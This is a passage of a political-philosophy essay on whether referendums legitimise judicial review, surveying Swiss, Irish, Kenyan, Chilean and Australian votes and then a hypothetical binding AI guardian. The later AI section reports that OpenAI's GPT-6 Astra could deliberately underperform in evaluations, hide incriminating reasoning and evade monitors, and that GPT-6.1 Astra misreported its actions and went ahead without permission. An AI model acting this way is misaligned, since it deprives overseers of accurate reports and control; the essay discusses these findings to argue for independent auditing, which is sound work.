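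A committee made up mostly of lawyers collected 58,690 valid signatures for an amendment that would let the Court hear complaints against federal legislation too. Under the text, which parliament published in the Bundesversammlung's *Bundesbeschluss über das Volksbegehren für die Erweiterung der Verfassungsgerichtsbarkeit* (1938), judges could have refused to apply a federal law unless the people had accepted it in a referendum. This resembles Ackerman's ranking of popular decisions above ordinary politics, and it avoids one of his difficulties, because a judge can easily check whether a referendum took place.

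*Angst vor der «Richterregierung»* (Rielle 2010) describes the campaign. Its title means "fear of government by judges", a phrase the Swiss government had used in its warning against the proposal. Nearly all the parties in parliament agreed with the government. Supporters answered that the authorities were using the urgency clause to pass measures they expected voters to reject. Each side therefore accused the other of taking power away from the people.

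The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Votation no 129* (1939) records 141,323 votes in favour and 347,340 against, or 28.9 per cent to 71.1, on a turnout of 46.55 per cent. Every canton voted no, though Geneva did so by only 23 votes. On the same day, voters accepted a different amendment, which made it harder for parliament to declare a measure urgent. Many apparently shared the lawyers' complaint but wanted a remedy that did not involve judges.

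The vote was not especially well informed. War was approaching, the campaign attracted little interest, and the result looked certain from early on. The government's report, Bundesrat (1937), also pointed out that the German, French and Italian versions of the proposal did not match. People who signed after reading only the French or Italian version could hardly have known that they were also proposing appeals against individual decisions by federal authorities.

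Still, voters clearly had in mind the question put to them, whereas one can argue that voters in most constitutional referendums were thinking of something else. The country has kept the rule since. When parliament revised the constitution in the 1990s, one chamber voted for review of federal statutes in individual cases and the other rejected it (Nationalrat 1999).

### Voting on everything at once

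On 1 July 1937, Irish voters approved a constitution that expressly allowed the High Court to decide whether any law was valid under it. But the ballot paper did not mention the High Court. Under the Irish Statute Book's *Plebiscite (Draft Constitution) Act, 1937* (1937), each voter marked an X to show whether they approved the whole draft.

The official figures in referendum.ie's *Plebiscite (Draft Constitution) Bill, 1937* are 685,105 votes in favour and 526,945 against, on a turnout of 75.84 per cent. The votes in favour were 56.5 per cent of the valid votes but only 39 per cent of the electorate. A tenth of the ballot papers were invalid. Voters were also electing a parliament that day by numbering the candidates in order of preference, so some may have written numbers on the plebiscite paper instead of an X.

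The draft also created a president, claimed Northern Ireland as national territory, banned divorce and praised woman's "life within the home". Somebody who wanted to loosen the country's ties with Britain could have voted yes without thinking about judges. A no vote would not have removed the judges' power either, because the 1922 constitution already let the High Court rule on the validity of laws. Parliament had been able to amend that constitution by ordinary statute, so the important change in 1937 was entrenchment, which is hard to notice in a long document.

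Kenya's vote on 4 August 2010 had a clearer result. The proposed constitution made any law inconsistent with it void and let courts declare a law invalid for violating the bill of rights. Capital FM's *Final Kenya vote tally out* gives the electoral commission's final count as 6,092,593 in favour (68.6 per cent of valid votes) and 2,795,059 against. Nation's *IIEC releases final referendum tally* reported that the commission's chairman put turnout at 71 per cent and said the text had also passed its regional test, winning more than a quarter of the vote in all eight provinces.

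Kenyans had strong reasons, largely unrelated to courts striking down laws, to want a new constitution. Violence after the 2007 election had killed more than a thousand people. The Wilson Center's *A New Dawn for Kenya* attributes the yes vote to concerns including an overpowerful presidency, weak regional government and inequality in land.

A large majority for a package can hide a majority against one of its parts. Suppose 100 voters approve a constitution by 68 to 32, roughly as Kenyans did, but only 40 of them, all yes voters, want judges to have the last word on rights. The other 28 yes voters dislike giving judges that power but care more about limiting the president. On a separate ballot, the same 100 people would have rejected the judges' power by 60 to 40.

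A defender can reply that constitutions are bargains. A small ethnic group may agree to a strong national government only because a court will protect the group. If citizens voted on each clause separately, they might approve the government and reject the court, leaving the group with half of a deal it had accepted as a whole. This is a fair point, and someone who votes yes while disliking the court has at least accepted it as part of the bargain. But the defender can then tell citizens only that the majority preferred this constitution to the old one, not that the majority wanted judges to settle disputes about rights.

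Rejections are no easier to interpret. In September 2022, Chileans voted on a draft constitution of 388 articles (Diario La Voz, *En 16 regiones de Chile se impuso la opción del rechazo*, 2022). Voting was compulsory and registration automatic, a combination Kreab calls unprecedented in Chile (*Plebiscito Constitucional 2022*, 2022). The electoral service counted 61.86 per cent against and 38.14 per cent in favour (Bravo, *Plebiscito 2022*, 2022), and turnout was nearly 86 per cent.

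The first article of Chile's proposed constitution, *Propuesta Nueva Constitución 2022* (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, 2022), declared the country plurinational, intercultural and ecological. Much later in the text, the draft replaced the Constitutional Tribunal with a new constitutional court. Rejecting the draft meant keeping the old tribunal, which could also strike down laws, so Chileans who thought judges should not have that power had no way to vote against it.

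In December 2023, Chileans rejected a second draft, from a more conservative body, by 55.76 per cent to 44.24, according to Decide Chile's *Informe Plebiscito Constitucional 2023* (2024). They therefore still have a constitution that dates from Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship, although 78 per cent of voters in 2020 chose to replace it. It would be strange to infer from the two rejections that Chileans endorse the existing constitution.

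A more recent refusal is similarly ambiguous. In November 2025, more than 60 per cent of Ecuador's voters voted against calling an assembly to write a new constitution. President Daniel Noboa had spent part of that year campaigning against the Constitutional Court, which had suspended parts of his security laws. Some people surely voted no to protect the Court, but its powers were not on the ballot, and voters also rejected his other proposals, including one to allow foreign military bases.

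Australia's question of 3 September 1988 was much shorter than Chile's draft but still joined three subjects. It asked voters to extend trial by jury, freedom of religion, and fair terms for people whose property a government takes. The main aim was to make state governments respect rights that already bound the national one. About 92 per cent of enrolled voters received ballot papers, going by the totals in Electoral Geography's *Australia. Referendum, 1988*. The Australian Electoral Commission lists 30.79 per cent in favour and no state with a majority.

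The 1988 campaign gives no particular reason to think Australians refused these rights because they distrusted courts, though they may have. The High Court had long reviewed legislation, and the question was written on that assumption. MoAD's *1988*, a page by the Museum of Australian Democracy, reprints extracts from the official arguments sent to voters. The No case warned of more power for the federal government and a threat to the funding of church schools, and neither side's extracts mention judges.

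### Powers that judges found later

In the United States, voters chose delegates to state conventions, which had to accept or reject the Constitution as a whole. Some conventions ratified it narrowly, including Virginia's by 89 votes to 79 and New York's by 30 to 27. Only Rhode Island held a direct popular vote, in 1788, and its voters rejected the Constitution by more than ten to one after most supporters stayed away. The text did not expressly give judges the power to strike down laws, which the Supreme Court claimed in *Marbury v. Madison* in 1803.

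Some Americans knew before ratification that judges might have this power. Hamilton had defended it in the New York press, and an opponent who wrote as "Brutus" had warned that nobody would be able to correct the judges' errors. A New Yorker who followed the argument and still voted for a delegate who supported ratification had some idea of what might happen. But the newspaper essays were not part of the text being ratified, and most Americans lived in other states. The First Amendment, which the Court applied in *Citizens United*, has an even weaker link to a popular vote because state legislatures ratified it.

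Israel's case is similar, but it did not even have ratifying conventions. In 1992 its parliament, the Knesset, passed the Basic Law on human dignity and liberty by 32 votes to 21, in a chamber of 120. The law allowed statutes to restrict the listed rights only under certain conditions, but it did not specify who would decide whether a statute met them. In the *Mizrahi* judgment of 1995, the Supreme Court upheld the debt-relief law at issue but held that courts could invalidate statutes that failed to meet the conditions. Like Hamilton, the judges inferred this power from the higher status of the law they were enforcing. Even if that inference is sound, it can't show that Israeli citizens chose the arrangement.

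Canada's Constitution Act of 1982 is more explicit, stating that any law inconsistent with the constitution is "of no force or effect", but no referendum approved it. The federal government and nine of the ten provinces agreed on the text, Quebec refused, and the British Parliament enacted it. Canadians had elected the governments that made the deal, so it had some democratic backing, though not the kind described in the ratification reply.

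Judges can expand a power even when a constitution grants it expressly. The Canadian Charter says that the state may deprive people of liberty only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice". Officials who had worked on the Charter told a parliamentary committee that this phrase meant fair procedure. In 1985, the Supreme Court gave their evidence little weight and held that the phrase also limits the content of laws. If Canadians had approved the Charter in a referendum based on the officials' explanation, they would have approved a narrower power than the one judges later used.

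In 1937, 685,105 Irish voters approved a new constitution in a referendum. The Irish courts held in 1965 that it protects personal rights it does not list, and in 1973 the Supreme Court used one of them, marital privacy, to strike down a ban on importing contraceptives. Parliament had passed that ban in 1935, only two years before the referendum, so it is very hard to believe that many of those voters thought they were letting judges remove it.

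Judges can also find a right after voters have rejected others. Four years after the Australian referendum, the High Court held that the constitution implies a freedom of political communication, though the text does not mention one. Nobody had asked voters about this freedom. The court relied on it to strike down a ban on political advertising on radio and television during elections, in a dispute much like the one in *Citizens United*.

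Swiss judges have partly got round the voters' refusal of 1939. They must still apply federal statutes that conflict with the Swiss constitution, but since 1999 the Federal Supreme Court has been willing to give European Convention rights priority over a conflicting statute.

Waluchow would probably see most of this as how a "living tree" constitution is supposed to develop. People who vote for broad words may well expect judges to develop them. That is a reasonable reading of some votes, and a stronger one if the campaign told voters to expect it. Otherwise the defender has to claim that voters in 1937 agreed to whatever later judges might make of phrases such as "personal rights", which starts to look like unlimited consent.

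### Adults without a vote

The reply's second premise, that each citizen had an equal say in the choice, is untrue of two of the founding decisions here. Enslaved people and almost all women had no vote on the US Constitution, and many states also excluded men who owned too little property. Switzerland's 1,223,536 electors in 1939 were all men, because women could not vote in federal referendums until 1971.

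A defender can tell Nora that her vote counted as much as anyone else's, but he can't say this to a woman in Virginia in 1788, who had no vote. Her descendants can now vote and so have a share in any future amendment, but that does not make the original decision one that citizens made as equals.

Excluding people from a popular vote weakens its authority whether the vote approves or refuses judicial review. Critics of judicial review who cite the Swiss vote have to admit that only half the adult population made that decision. The canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, where only 13.4 per cent voted for the 1939 initiative, is an awkward example for them because judges later overruled a popular vote there to give women an equal say. In 1990 the canton's men voted again to keep women out of cantonal politics, and later that year the Federal Supreme Court used its long-standing power over the cantons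 to order the canton to admit them.

The votes in Ireland, Australia, Kenya and Chile were more inclusive, since women voted on the same terms as men in all four. In Ireland in 1937, some feminists campaigned against the clauses about women's place in the home. Kenyans had to register to vote, so the 71 per cent turnout figure excludes adults who had not registered.

### Who controls the next vote?

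If voters can correct a court after it enlarges its power, the original vote matters less. Ireland is the best example. After Irish judges recognised a right to marital privacy, opponents of abortion feared that the courts would extend it to abortion, and in 1983 voters added a ban to the constitution. They removed it in 2018. Parliament proposed both amendments, and each needed only a simple majority of those voting.

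In 1951 Australians had a chance to reverse the effect of a court ruling. In March the High Court struck down a law that dissolved the Communist Party, ruling that the national parliament lacked the power to pass it. The government asked voters for that power in September, but the proposal failed, with 49.44 per cent voting yes according to the Electoral Commission's table. Voters were refusing to give politicians a power, and may not have thought much about the judges.

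In Kenya, judges decided whether there would be a vote. The Building Bridges Initiative grew out of a 2018 truce between President Uhuru Kenyatta and his rival Raila Odinga. It led to a bill that would have amended the 2010 constitution in dozens of places, for example by restoring the office of prime minister and adding 70 parliamentary constituencies. Its promoters used the popular initiative procedure. They collected the required million signatures, then won the approval of most county assemblies and of parliament.

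Kenya's High Court stopped the proposed constitutional amendments in May 2021, before any referendum. The judges held that the constitution has a basic structure, which the people can alter only by exercising their constituent power in four steps: civic education, public participation, debate in a constituent assembly, and a referendum. The Court of Appeal largely agreed in August. The constitution that Kenyans approved in 2010 sets out amendment procedures in some detail, and they do not include a constituent assembly.

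The Supreme Court rejected the four-step doctrine in March 2022 but still found the bill unconstitutional. A majority held that a president may not start a popular initiative, which is reserved for ordinary citizens, and that the public had no proper chance to comment on the new constituencies.

The Supreme Court's decision can be defended as faithful to the 2010 vote. Kenyans had approved a procedure for citizens, and a president had tried to use it for a plan of his own. On this view, the judges were doing what Hamilton described, holding an agent to the people's instructions. The High Court's doctrine is harder to defend this way, because it would have let judges create a new procedure for remaking the constitution. Both decisions are a problem for the view, held by Kis, that the people can always overrule the judges by amendment, because the judges also decide what counts as a valid attempt.

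In January 2024, Israel's Supreme Court voted eight to seven to strike down an amendment to a Basic Law that would have stopped judges from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. The judges thus removed a limit that the legislature had placed on their power, although Israeli citizens have never voted on judicial review.

### The nearest thing to a choice

For citizens to make an informed choice of strong review, the ballot question would need to be about review, the text would need to state the court's power, and every adult would need to be able to vote. None of the five national votes both met these conditions and ended in a yes.

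| Vote | Was the question specifically about review? | What did the text do about a court's power over legislation? | Could women vote? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland 1937 | No | Stated it expressly | Yes | Approved |
| Switzerland 1939 | Yes | Created it, except for laws accepted by referendum | No | Refused |
| Australia 1988 | No | Added rights for existing courts to enforce | Yes | Refused |
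| Kenya 2010 | No | Stated it expressly | Yes | Approved |
| Chile 2022 | No | Moved it to a new court | Yes | Refused |

Switzerland asked its voters the right question, but even a yes vote would have created a system weaker than strong review, because parliament could have protected a law by getting the people to accept it.

Kenya comes closest among the approvals. Voters could read in the draft, in plain words, that judges would be able to void acts of parliament, and a large majority spread across the country approved it. Nobody knows how many would have kept that clause if they could have struck it out. Ireland's majority was smaller and its campaign more partisan, but Irish voters can take back the judges' power by the same simple majority that granted it, which matters at least as much to a citizen who loses in court. They can do so only if parliament agrees to ask them.

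## Would a referendum give a binding AI guardian the same legitimacy as a ratified court?

In all of these votes, the reviewers were, or would have been, human judges, but the ratification reply doesn't depend on that. If citizens can make strong review legitimate by choosing it, they could presumably choose a reviewer that is not a person.

Suppose Nora's country had voted not on a court but on a binding AI guardian, an AI system with final authority to invalidate laws that it finds contrary to the bill of rights. Everything else stays the same. After a long debate, the voters approve the guardian by 55 to 45, and Nora is one of the 45. Like the court, the guardian can act only when somebody complains about a law, and reversing one of its rulings takes a constitutional amendment, which needs 75 of the 100 votes. A few years later, it strikes down the ban on gambling advertisements. Nora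 and the other 69 supporters of the ban are five votes short of restoring it.

This section also assumes that the system can follow a legal argument and write a competent opinion, because a system that could not would be a bad choice for reasons unrelated to democracy.

### The argument from parity

Nora has an equal vote in a referendum on the guardian, just as she would in one on the court. If that vote gives her a reason to accept rulings by nine judges, it is hard to see why it would not also give her a reason to accept rulings by software.

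Considering different kinds of consent leads to much the same conclusion. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) assesses AI in government against five social contract theories, from Hobbes to Nozick, and distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. The 55 gave explicit consent to the guardian, as they would have to the court, and the 45 did not. Citizens who come of age later give at most tacit consent, and their silence is equally weak evidence of it in both cases. Only hypothetical consent can differ, because whether free and equal persons could accept a reviewer depends on what the reviewer is like.

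An AI guardian may seem to treat citizens more equally than a court does. Judges are citizens who have more say over rights than other citizens. If a machine makes the final decision, no citizen seems to have that privilege.

A more accurate guardian would also strengthen Kis's case for judicial review, since he defends whichever procedure is more likely to reach correct decisions. He adds that if a better procedure was feasible, a citizen who loses under a worse one has grounds to suspect that the majority prefers the worse procedure because the majority benefits from its mistakes. She may then conclude that the procedure does not treat her as an equal. If an AI guardian were clearly more accurate than judges, the citizens with this complaint would be those whose country had kept its judges.

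The guardian would have to be quite good, though. If nine judges each have a 0.6 chance of being right and err independently, their majority has a 0.73 chance by Condorcet's theorem. Nine identical copies of an AI system with a 0.6 chance would still have a 0.6 chance, because they would all make the same mistakes. Real judges don't err independently either, since many of them had the same kind of education, so 0.73 probably overstates the court's accuracy.

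Nobody has a list of correct answers about free speech and gambling advertisements to measure how accurately judges or an AI system decide. For judges, Kis relies on features of the procedure, such as their freedom from electoral pressure. For an AI system, the comparable evidence would be how its developers built it and how it behaves when they are not watching. So the argument from accuracy depends on what citizens can find out about the system.

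The parity argument is right about the vote. A fair referendum would give the guardian the same permission to act as it would give a court, and officials who voted no would have the same reason to set it up. But voters can't make every procedure acceptable by choosing it, as the example of the elected dictator showed, so the guardian's legitimacy also depends on what kind of reviewer it is.

### What would the voters be choosing?

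*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that voters could authorise a binding AI guardian at all. One of its arguments against replacing voting with AI is that political legitimacy is rooted in informed consent, and nobody can commit to something they do not understand. AI systems process language through complex pattern recognition that people can hardly interpret, so the argument applies to a referendum on an AI guardian too.

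As it stands, this argument would also invalidate patients' consent to anaesthetics whose chemistry they could not explain, and voters' ratification of a court, since no voter understands what goes on in a judge's brain. But patients do know what an anaesthetic is for, roughly what can go wrong, and that somebody will be watching them. Voters similarly know that judges can be vain, loyal to a party or open to bribes, which is why courts have rules about gifts and about stepping aside. Few voters know as much about how an AI system might go wrong, and some of its failures may have no human counterpart.

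Courts also have a record for voters to judge, and the guardian would have nothing comparable on the day of the referendum. Charles defends the fairness of courts partly by arguing that people, on reflection, already think they are fair. He quotes Waldron's comment that it is remarkable how Al Gore's supporters accepted *Bush v. Gore*, the Supreme Court's ruling on the 2000 presidential election, and he treats this kind of acceptance as circumstantial evidence of fairness. The evidence is not very strong, because people also put up with what they cannot change. Still, voters choosing a court can look at courts elsewhere and at their own country's judges in other kinds of case.

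On a ballot paper, "an AI system" could mean one particular version, which experts could examine before the vote, or an office that different systems will fill over the years. Voters would know more about what they were getting if they approved one version, but they might be unable to replace it later. Approving an office would authorise successors that nobody has built yet. Voters who approve a court also authorise judges they have never heard of, but they know roughly what sort of people become judges and who appoints them.

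Somebody also has to choose the system's training data and objectives. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that citizens should be able to deliberate about the use of data, the objectives of algorithms and the means of redress, because otherwise an unaccountable elite may control the technology. That demand seems reasonable for a guardian. Suppose the developer has told the system to favour free speech over consumer protection in doubtful cases. This would largely decide the case about gambling advertisements before anyone brought it. If the instruction wasn't in the text that voters approved, the 55 did not choose it, even though the two countries' bills of rights are identical.

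A government could publish the system's instructions and put them to a vote. That would help, but developers also shape a system through training, which is much harder to describe on a ballot. Voters would then need a way to tell whether the system followed its published instructions.

### Could citizens check its conduct?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, meaning roughly that it does more of what people intend and stays within what they authorise. In simulated coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor did.

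OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. The company watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to escape detection, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them while carrying out sabotage the testers had asked for.

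These findings come mostly from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra would do so unprompted. Nobody designed Astra to review laws, either. But the findings do show that a system can become harder to check even as its behaviour improves. Someone who already trusts the guardian may care mostly about its behaviour, but Nora, who voted against it, needs a way to find out whether it deserves that trust.

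Later that month, OpenAI abandoned its planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Reuters report in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor, sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* between keeping a model within its scope and stopping it from giving up on difficult tasks.

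The tests found the faults, and the company gave up a product because of them, so a defender of the guardian can say that the testing worked. But the developer ran the tests, set the standard and decided what to do about the result. Citizens would need somebody else to do this for a guardian, with full access to the system and no stake in its success. Some faults would also be harder to find than others. Everyone would see that the guardian had exceeded its powers if it ruled on a law that nobody had complained about, but people might never find out if it gave false reasons for striking down the gambling ban.

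Judges can hide their reasons too. A judge who owes her career to a casino owner can write a respectable opinion about free speech, and no one can monitor her thoughts. An AI system may be easier to test for impartiality. Charles holds that a fair procedure should give the same result if the two litigants change sides. This is mostly a thought experiment with judges, since they would remember the first hearing. But an examiner could give the guardian the same case a thousand times, changing only the parties' names, religions or home towns. Such tests could provide better evidence of impartiality than anyone has ever had about a judge.

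Testing would provide good evidence only if the system behaved the same way in tests as in real cases, and OpenAI's findings about evasion make that less certain. The advantage over judges could therefore be large in principle but hard to rely on with the methods OpenAI describes. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

### Would it be a fair and suitable procedure?

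On Charles's account, a majority may hand over its power to decide an issue only if something other than majority voting can properly decide it, and if the new procedure is fair and suited to the issue. The guardian and the court would apply the same bill of rights, so if a majority may hand over questions of rights at all, it may hand them to either one.

Charles thinks a fair procedure for settling a dispute must give each side an equal opportunity to persuade, and the judge must not choose the winner before hearing the arguments. She may be sceptical about prisoners' petitions in general, but she may not decide in advance to refuse them all. A hearing before a computer system still matters if a better argument from the gambling companies' opponents would have produced a different ruling. That seems to be enough for Charles, even if the system's answer to every possible case was, in effect,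 settled before the hearing began.

He thinks transparency is one of the qualities that make courts suitable for questions of rights. To illustrate it, he quotes Justice Clarence Thomas, who wants to write opinions that somebody at the kitchen table can understand without agreeing with a word. An AI system could probably write such opinions well. Published reasons also help critics show what a court has overlooked, though they are less useful if they had little to do with the decision. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how Bertsou and colleagues compare decisions made by human experts with those made by AI. Both promise efficient results based on evidence, but AI can make public decisions harder to understand, question and hold to account.

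The guardian might do better than judges at principled reasoning. Charles follows the legal scholar Herbert Wechsler, who said judges should rely on grounds they would also apply in other cases, including cases where they favoured the opposing interest. Candidates for a court usually avoid answering questions about hypothetical cases, but officials could give the system several hundred of them before the referendum and publish its answers. Voters could then see whether it protected an unpopular religious group's advertisements as firmly as a casino's.

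Deliberation is harder to reproduce. In a court, the judges deliberate with the litigants and then with each other. The guardian could question the litigants, but nine copies of it would have little to teach each other. It would also be less likely to produce a serious dissent. Justice Stevens's dissent in *Citizens United* gave the losing side an argument to use later and some evidence that the Court had understood its case.

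An AI guardian's impartiality is also in doubt when its developer has an interest in the case. Suppose the legislature taxes AI companies heavily, and the guardian's developer complains that the tax violates its right to property. A judge with shares in the company would leave the case to her colleagues, but the guardian has none, so the country would need a separate court for such cases.

An ideal AI guardian might still meet Charles's conditions. He defends an *ideal* court and admits that real ones may fall well short, so the fair comparison is with an ideal guardian. His conditions mostly concern how a reviewer treats the people who appear before it, which is a separate matter from what everyone else can do about the reviewer.

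### Being overruled by a machine

The guardian raises no citizen above the others, but this advantage is smaller than it looks because a coin toss would have it too. Waldron wants citizens to have an equal say, and neither the guardian nor a coin toss gives them one.

The people who choose the guardian's training material, write its instructions and release new versions would also have a good deal of influence over it. If there were forty of them, the country would have replaced nine judges, whose names anyone can look up, with forty company employees. The employees would not decide each case, and they might try to keep their own opinions out of the system. But they would still be citizens, or perhaps foreigners, with far more influence over disputed rights than Nora has.

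*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes private companies that set rules on a massive scale as having power without recognised authorship. It argues that government by algorithm becomes "governance by no one" unless it has comprehensible justifications, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration. The paper uses legitimacy in the sociological sense, which depends on whether people recognise an authority. A guardian that everybody liked could have that kind of legitimacy and still owe Nora an answer. But it would also be sensible for her to demand these three things. The referendum partly meets the requirement for identifiable authors, because it identifies the 55 as the people who adopted the arrangement, but it doesn't identify anyone who will answer for the ruling on gambling advertisements.

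The philosopher Sean Donahue has a different objection. *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (Donahue 2025) compares rule by AI with epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. According to Stone's *Paper*, a short notice of the article, Donahue holds that common objections to epistocracy may not apply to AI. He still considers epistocracy flawed because it would deny peoples the chance for collective moral achievement.

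Imagine two countries that stop holding child prisoners in solitary confinement. In one, citizens argue about it for years before persuading the legislature to ban it. In the other, an AI guardian strikes it down within an hour of receiving a complaint. The children are equally safe, but only the first country's citizens have worked out for themselves that they were doing something wrong. This resembles Howard's idea that settling the law is part of every citizen's moral work.

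The objection seems right that something is missing in the second country, but it's harder to say how much that should count. The children in the cells would surely prefer the quick ruling. The objection also applies to courts, since most citizens take no part in a judge's decision. But judges at least belong to the people whose achievement the ruling is, and campaigners may spend decades changing judges' minds. Campaigners could argue before the guardian too, but if it is a fixed system, they could win only by finding an argument it would already accept.

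A defender might answer that adopting the guardian was itself a moral achievement, because the 55 recognised their own limits and acted on them. That may be true in the sense that hiring a good accountant shows good judgment, but the citizens would still have less to work out for themselves afterwards.

### New judges and new versions

Kis relies on amendment to keep judges under control. Amendment works the same way in both versions of Nora's country, since it takes 75 votes against either reviewer. The reviewers differ in how they change over time.

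Citizens cannot vote judges out, but judges retire, and elected officials choose their successors. Kis says this gives judges' authority "an impeccably democratic genealogy". The public also gains some influence over the court, though slowly. Suppose nine judges each serve 18 years, with one leaving every two years. If supporters of the gambling ban keep winning elections, the officials they elect will have chosen five of the nine judges after ten years. Those judges may then uphold a new ban. The supporters would need only a majority at ordinary elections, not the five extra votes they lack for an amendment. Where judges serve for life, as on the US Supreme Court, the process is less predictable and can take much longer.

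If voters approved one frozen version of the guardian, later elections would not change its outlook, and it would apply that same outlook to new laws ten or fifty years later. A court ratified in 1963 has different judges today, even if its powers have not changed, so a frozen guardian would bind later generations more tightly than most courts do. Charles mentions a theory by Ross Carrick in which people transfer powers to an institution as they might transfer property to a trustee. Once they have set the terms, they can no longer direct how the institution uses those powers, and a frozen guardian would hold them without ever being replaced.

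Freezing the system has some advantages. Nobody could quietly change it, and voters would keep the version that experts had examined. Legislators could also test a draft law on a copy and find out in an afternoon whether it would survive, whereas under a court they may have to wait years.

But this would make the exchange Kis hopes for between legislators and judges one-sided. Legislators could keep submitting drafts until one passed, but a frozen guardian would learn nothing from them.

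A system that its developer updates could adapt, but citizens would not control how. If the developer released a new version every year, the country would be on its tenth or eleventh version by the tenth year, although the 55 voted for the first. Each release would be like a private company replacing all nine judges on the same day. Citizens also could not assume that each version would be an improvement, since GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in some of the respects that matter most here.

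Charles's remark about gradual dictatorship also applies here. He suggests that even if every step is permissible, the body receiving the power may at some point become unsuitable for it, and the transfer would then probably stop being legitimate. It would be hard to say which of ten updates had made an AI guardian unsuitable, especially if the developer described them all as routine.

If the developer were foreign, citizens would have even less control. The international human rights courts that Kis also wants to defend do not answer to the country whose laws they reject either, but they apply conventions that states have committed to respect, and people can name and criticise their judges. A company's update policy has neither of these features unless the country insists on them.

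The obvious fix is to have elected officials approve each version, much as the US Senate confirms judges. A new version would then have the same kind of democratic backing as a new judge. But a government could reject every version until it found one that upheld its own laws, then approve that one in a single vote. Getting a court to do the same would take years, because judges leave one at a time.

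A country could avoid this problem by using nine systems from different developers and letting elected officials replace one every two years. The systems would be less likely to share every mistake, and no single government could quickly change them all. Of the arrangements considered so far, this one comes closest to giving citizens the control they have over a court. It would also be unusually complicated to explain in a referendum campaign, and the systems' conduct would still be hard to check.

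### Should the first vote expire?

Regular renewal votes would help later citizens under a guardian just as they would under a court. The case for holding the first one early is stronger for a guardian, because people would know so little about it at the original referendum. After five years, they could read its rulings, see who had won and lost, and judge whether the published reasons made sense. A country might therefore wait 20 years before voting on whether to renew a new court, but only five for a new guardian.

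If the guardian's authority lapsed unless voters renewed it, as Jefferson wanted for laws, a busy or divided legislature could not leave it in place for decades by doing nothing. The constitution would have to specify who took over if it lapsed.

Voters also need a workable alternative to the guardian. Suppose a country closes its constitutional court when the guardian starts work. Twenty years later, few lawyers would have experience of deciding such cases, and voters might renew the guardian's authority because the alternative looked chaotic. A vote to renew would then be poor evidence that they approved of the guardian. The country could avoid this by keeping a small court that decided, say, one case in ten, which would also let voters compare the court's rulings with the guardian's.

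A legislature with the last word would be an easier fallback to keep ready, because it would have been passing laws all along. But its members might still lose the habit of thinking about rights if they spent 20 years testing drafts on the guardian.

### When would the guardian stop being binding?

Some limits change how long the system has the last word, while others take the last word away from it. The gambling ban shows the difference, assuming that legislators vote as the 100 citizens would.

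| Design | What happens to the ban after the system finds against it? | Is the system binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent authority | It stays void unless 75 vote for an amendment | Yes |
| Authority that lapses after five years unless voters renew it | It stays void at least until the authority lapses, unless 75 vote for an amendment | Yes, until the authority lapses |
| Override by two-thirds of the legislature | 67 votes restore it, so its 70 supporters succeed | Yes, against smaller majorities |
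| Override by a simple majority | 51 votes restore it | No |
| Advisory opinions | It stays in force unless the legislature repeals it | No |

An expiry date leaves Nora's complaint in place for five years at a time, but she knows when she can next act on it. A two-thirds override helps her with the gambling ban because the ban is popular. It would not help with a law that 60 citizens supported.

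Once a simple majority of the legislature can restore a law, the system is no longer a binding guardian. Nora's representatives make the final decision, and the referendum has to justify much less. Charles's extra conditions would not apply either, because he reserves them for transfers that a simple majority cannot undo. This design could keep much of the guardian's appeal. The system would flag a possible violation, legislators would have to answer it in public, and if they still supported the law, they could pass it again.

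A legislature can have the power to override rulings on rights and hardly ever use it, as in Canada. Legislators might be even more reluctant to overrule an AI system with a reputation for accuracy, because opponents could accuse them of ignoring the country's most reliable adviser. If the reputation were deserved, this reluctance might do a lot of good. But the system would then decide many questions of rights because politicians were afraid to disagree with it, an arrangement that voters had not approved.

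The same could happen if human judges kept the formal power and the system only drafted their rulings. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy* mentions a right to a human decision, which this arrangement would formally satisfy. Suppose the judges signed 400 consecutive drafts without changing a result. They might have agreed with all 400 after careful thought, or they might have stopped reading them. To tell which, we would need to know how long they spent on each case, whether they heard the litigants themselves, and whether they could have written a different ruling without the system's help. If they couldn't, the system would be the real guardian, even though no referendum had approved it.
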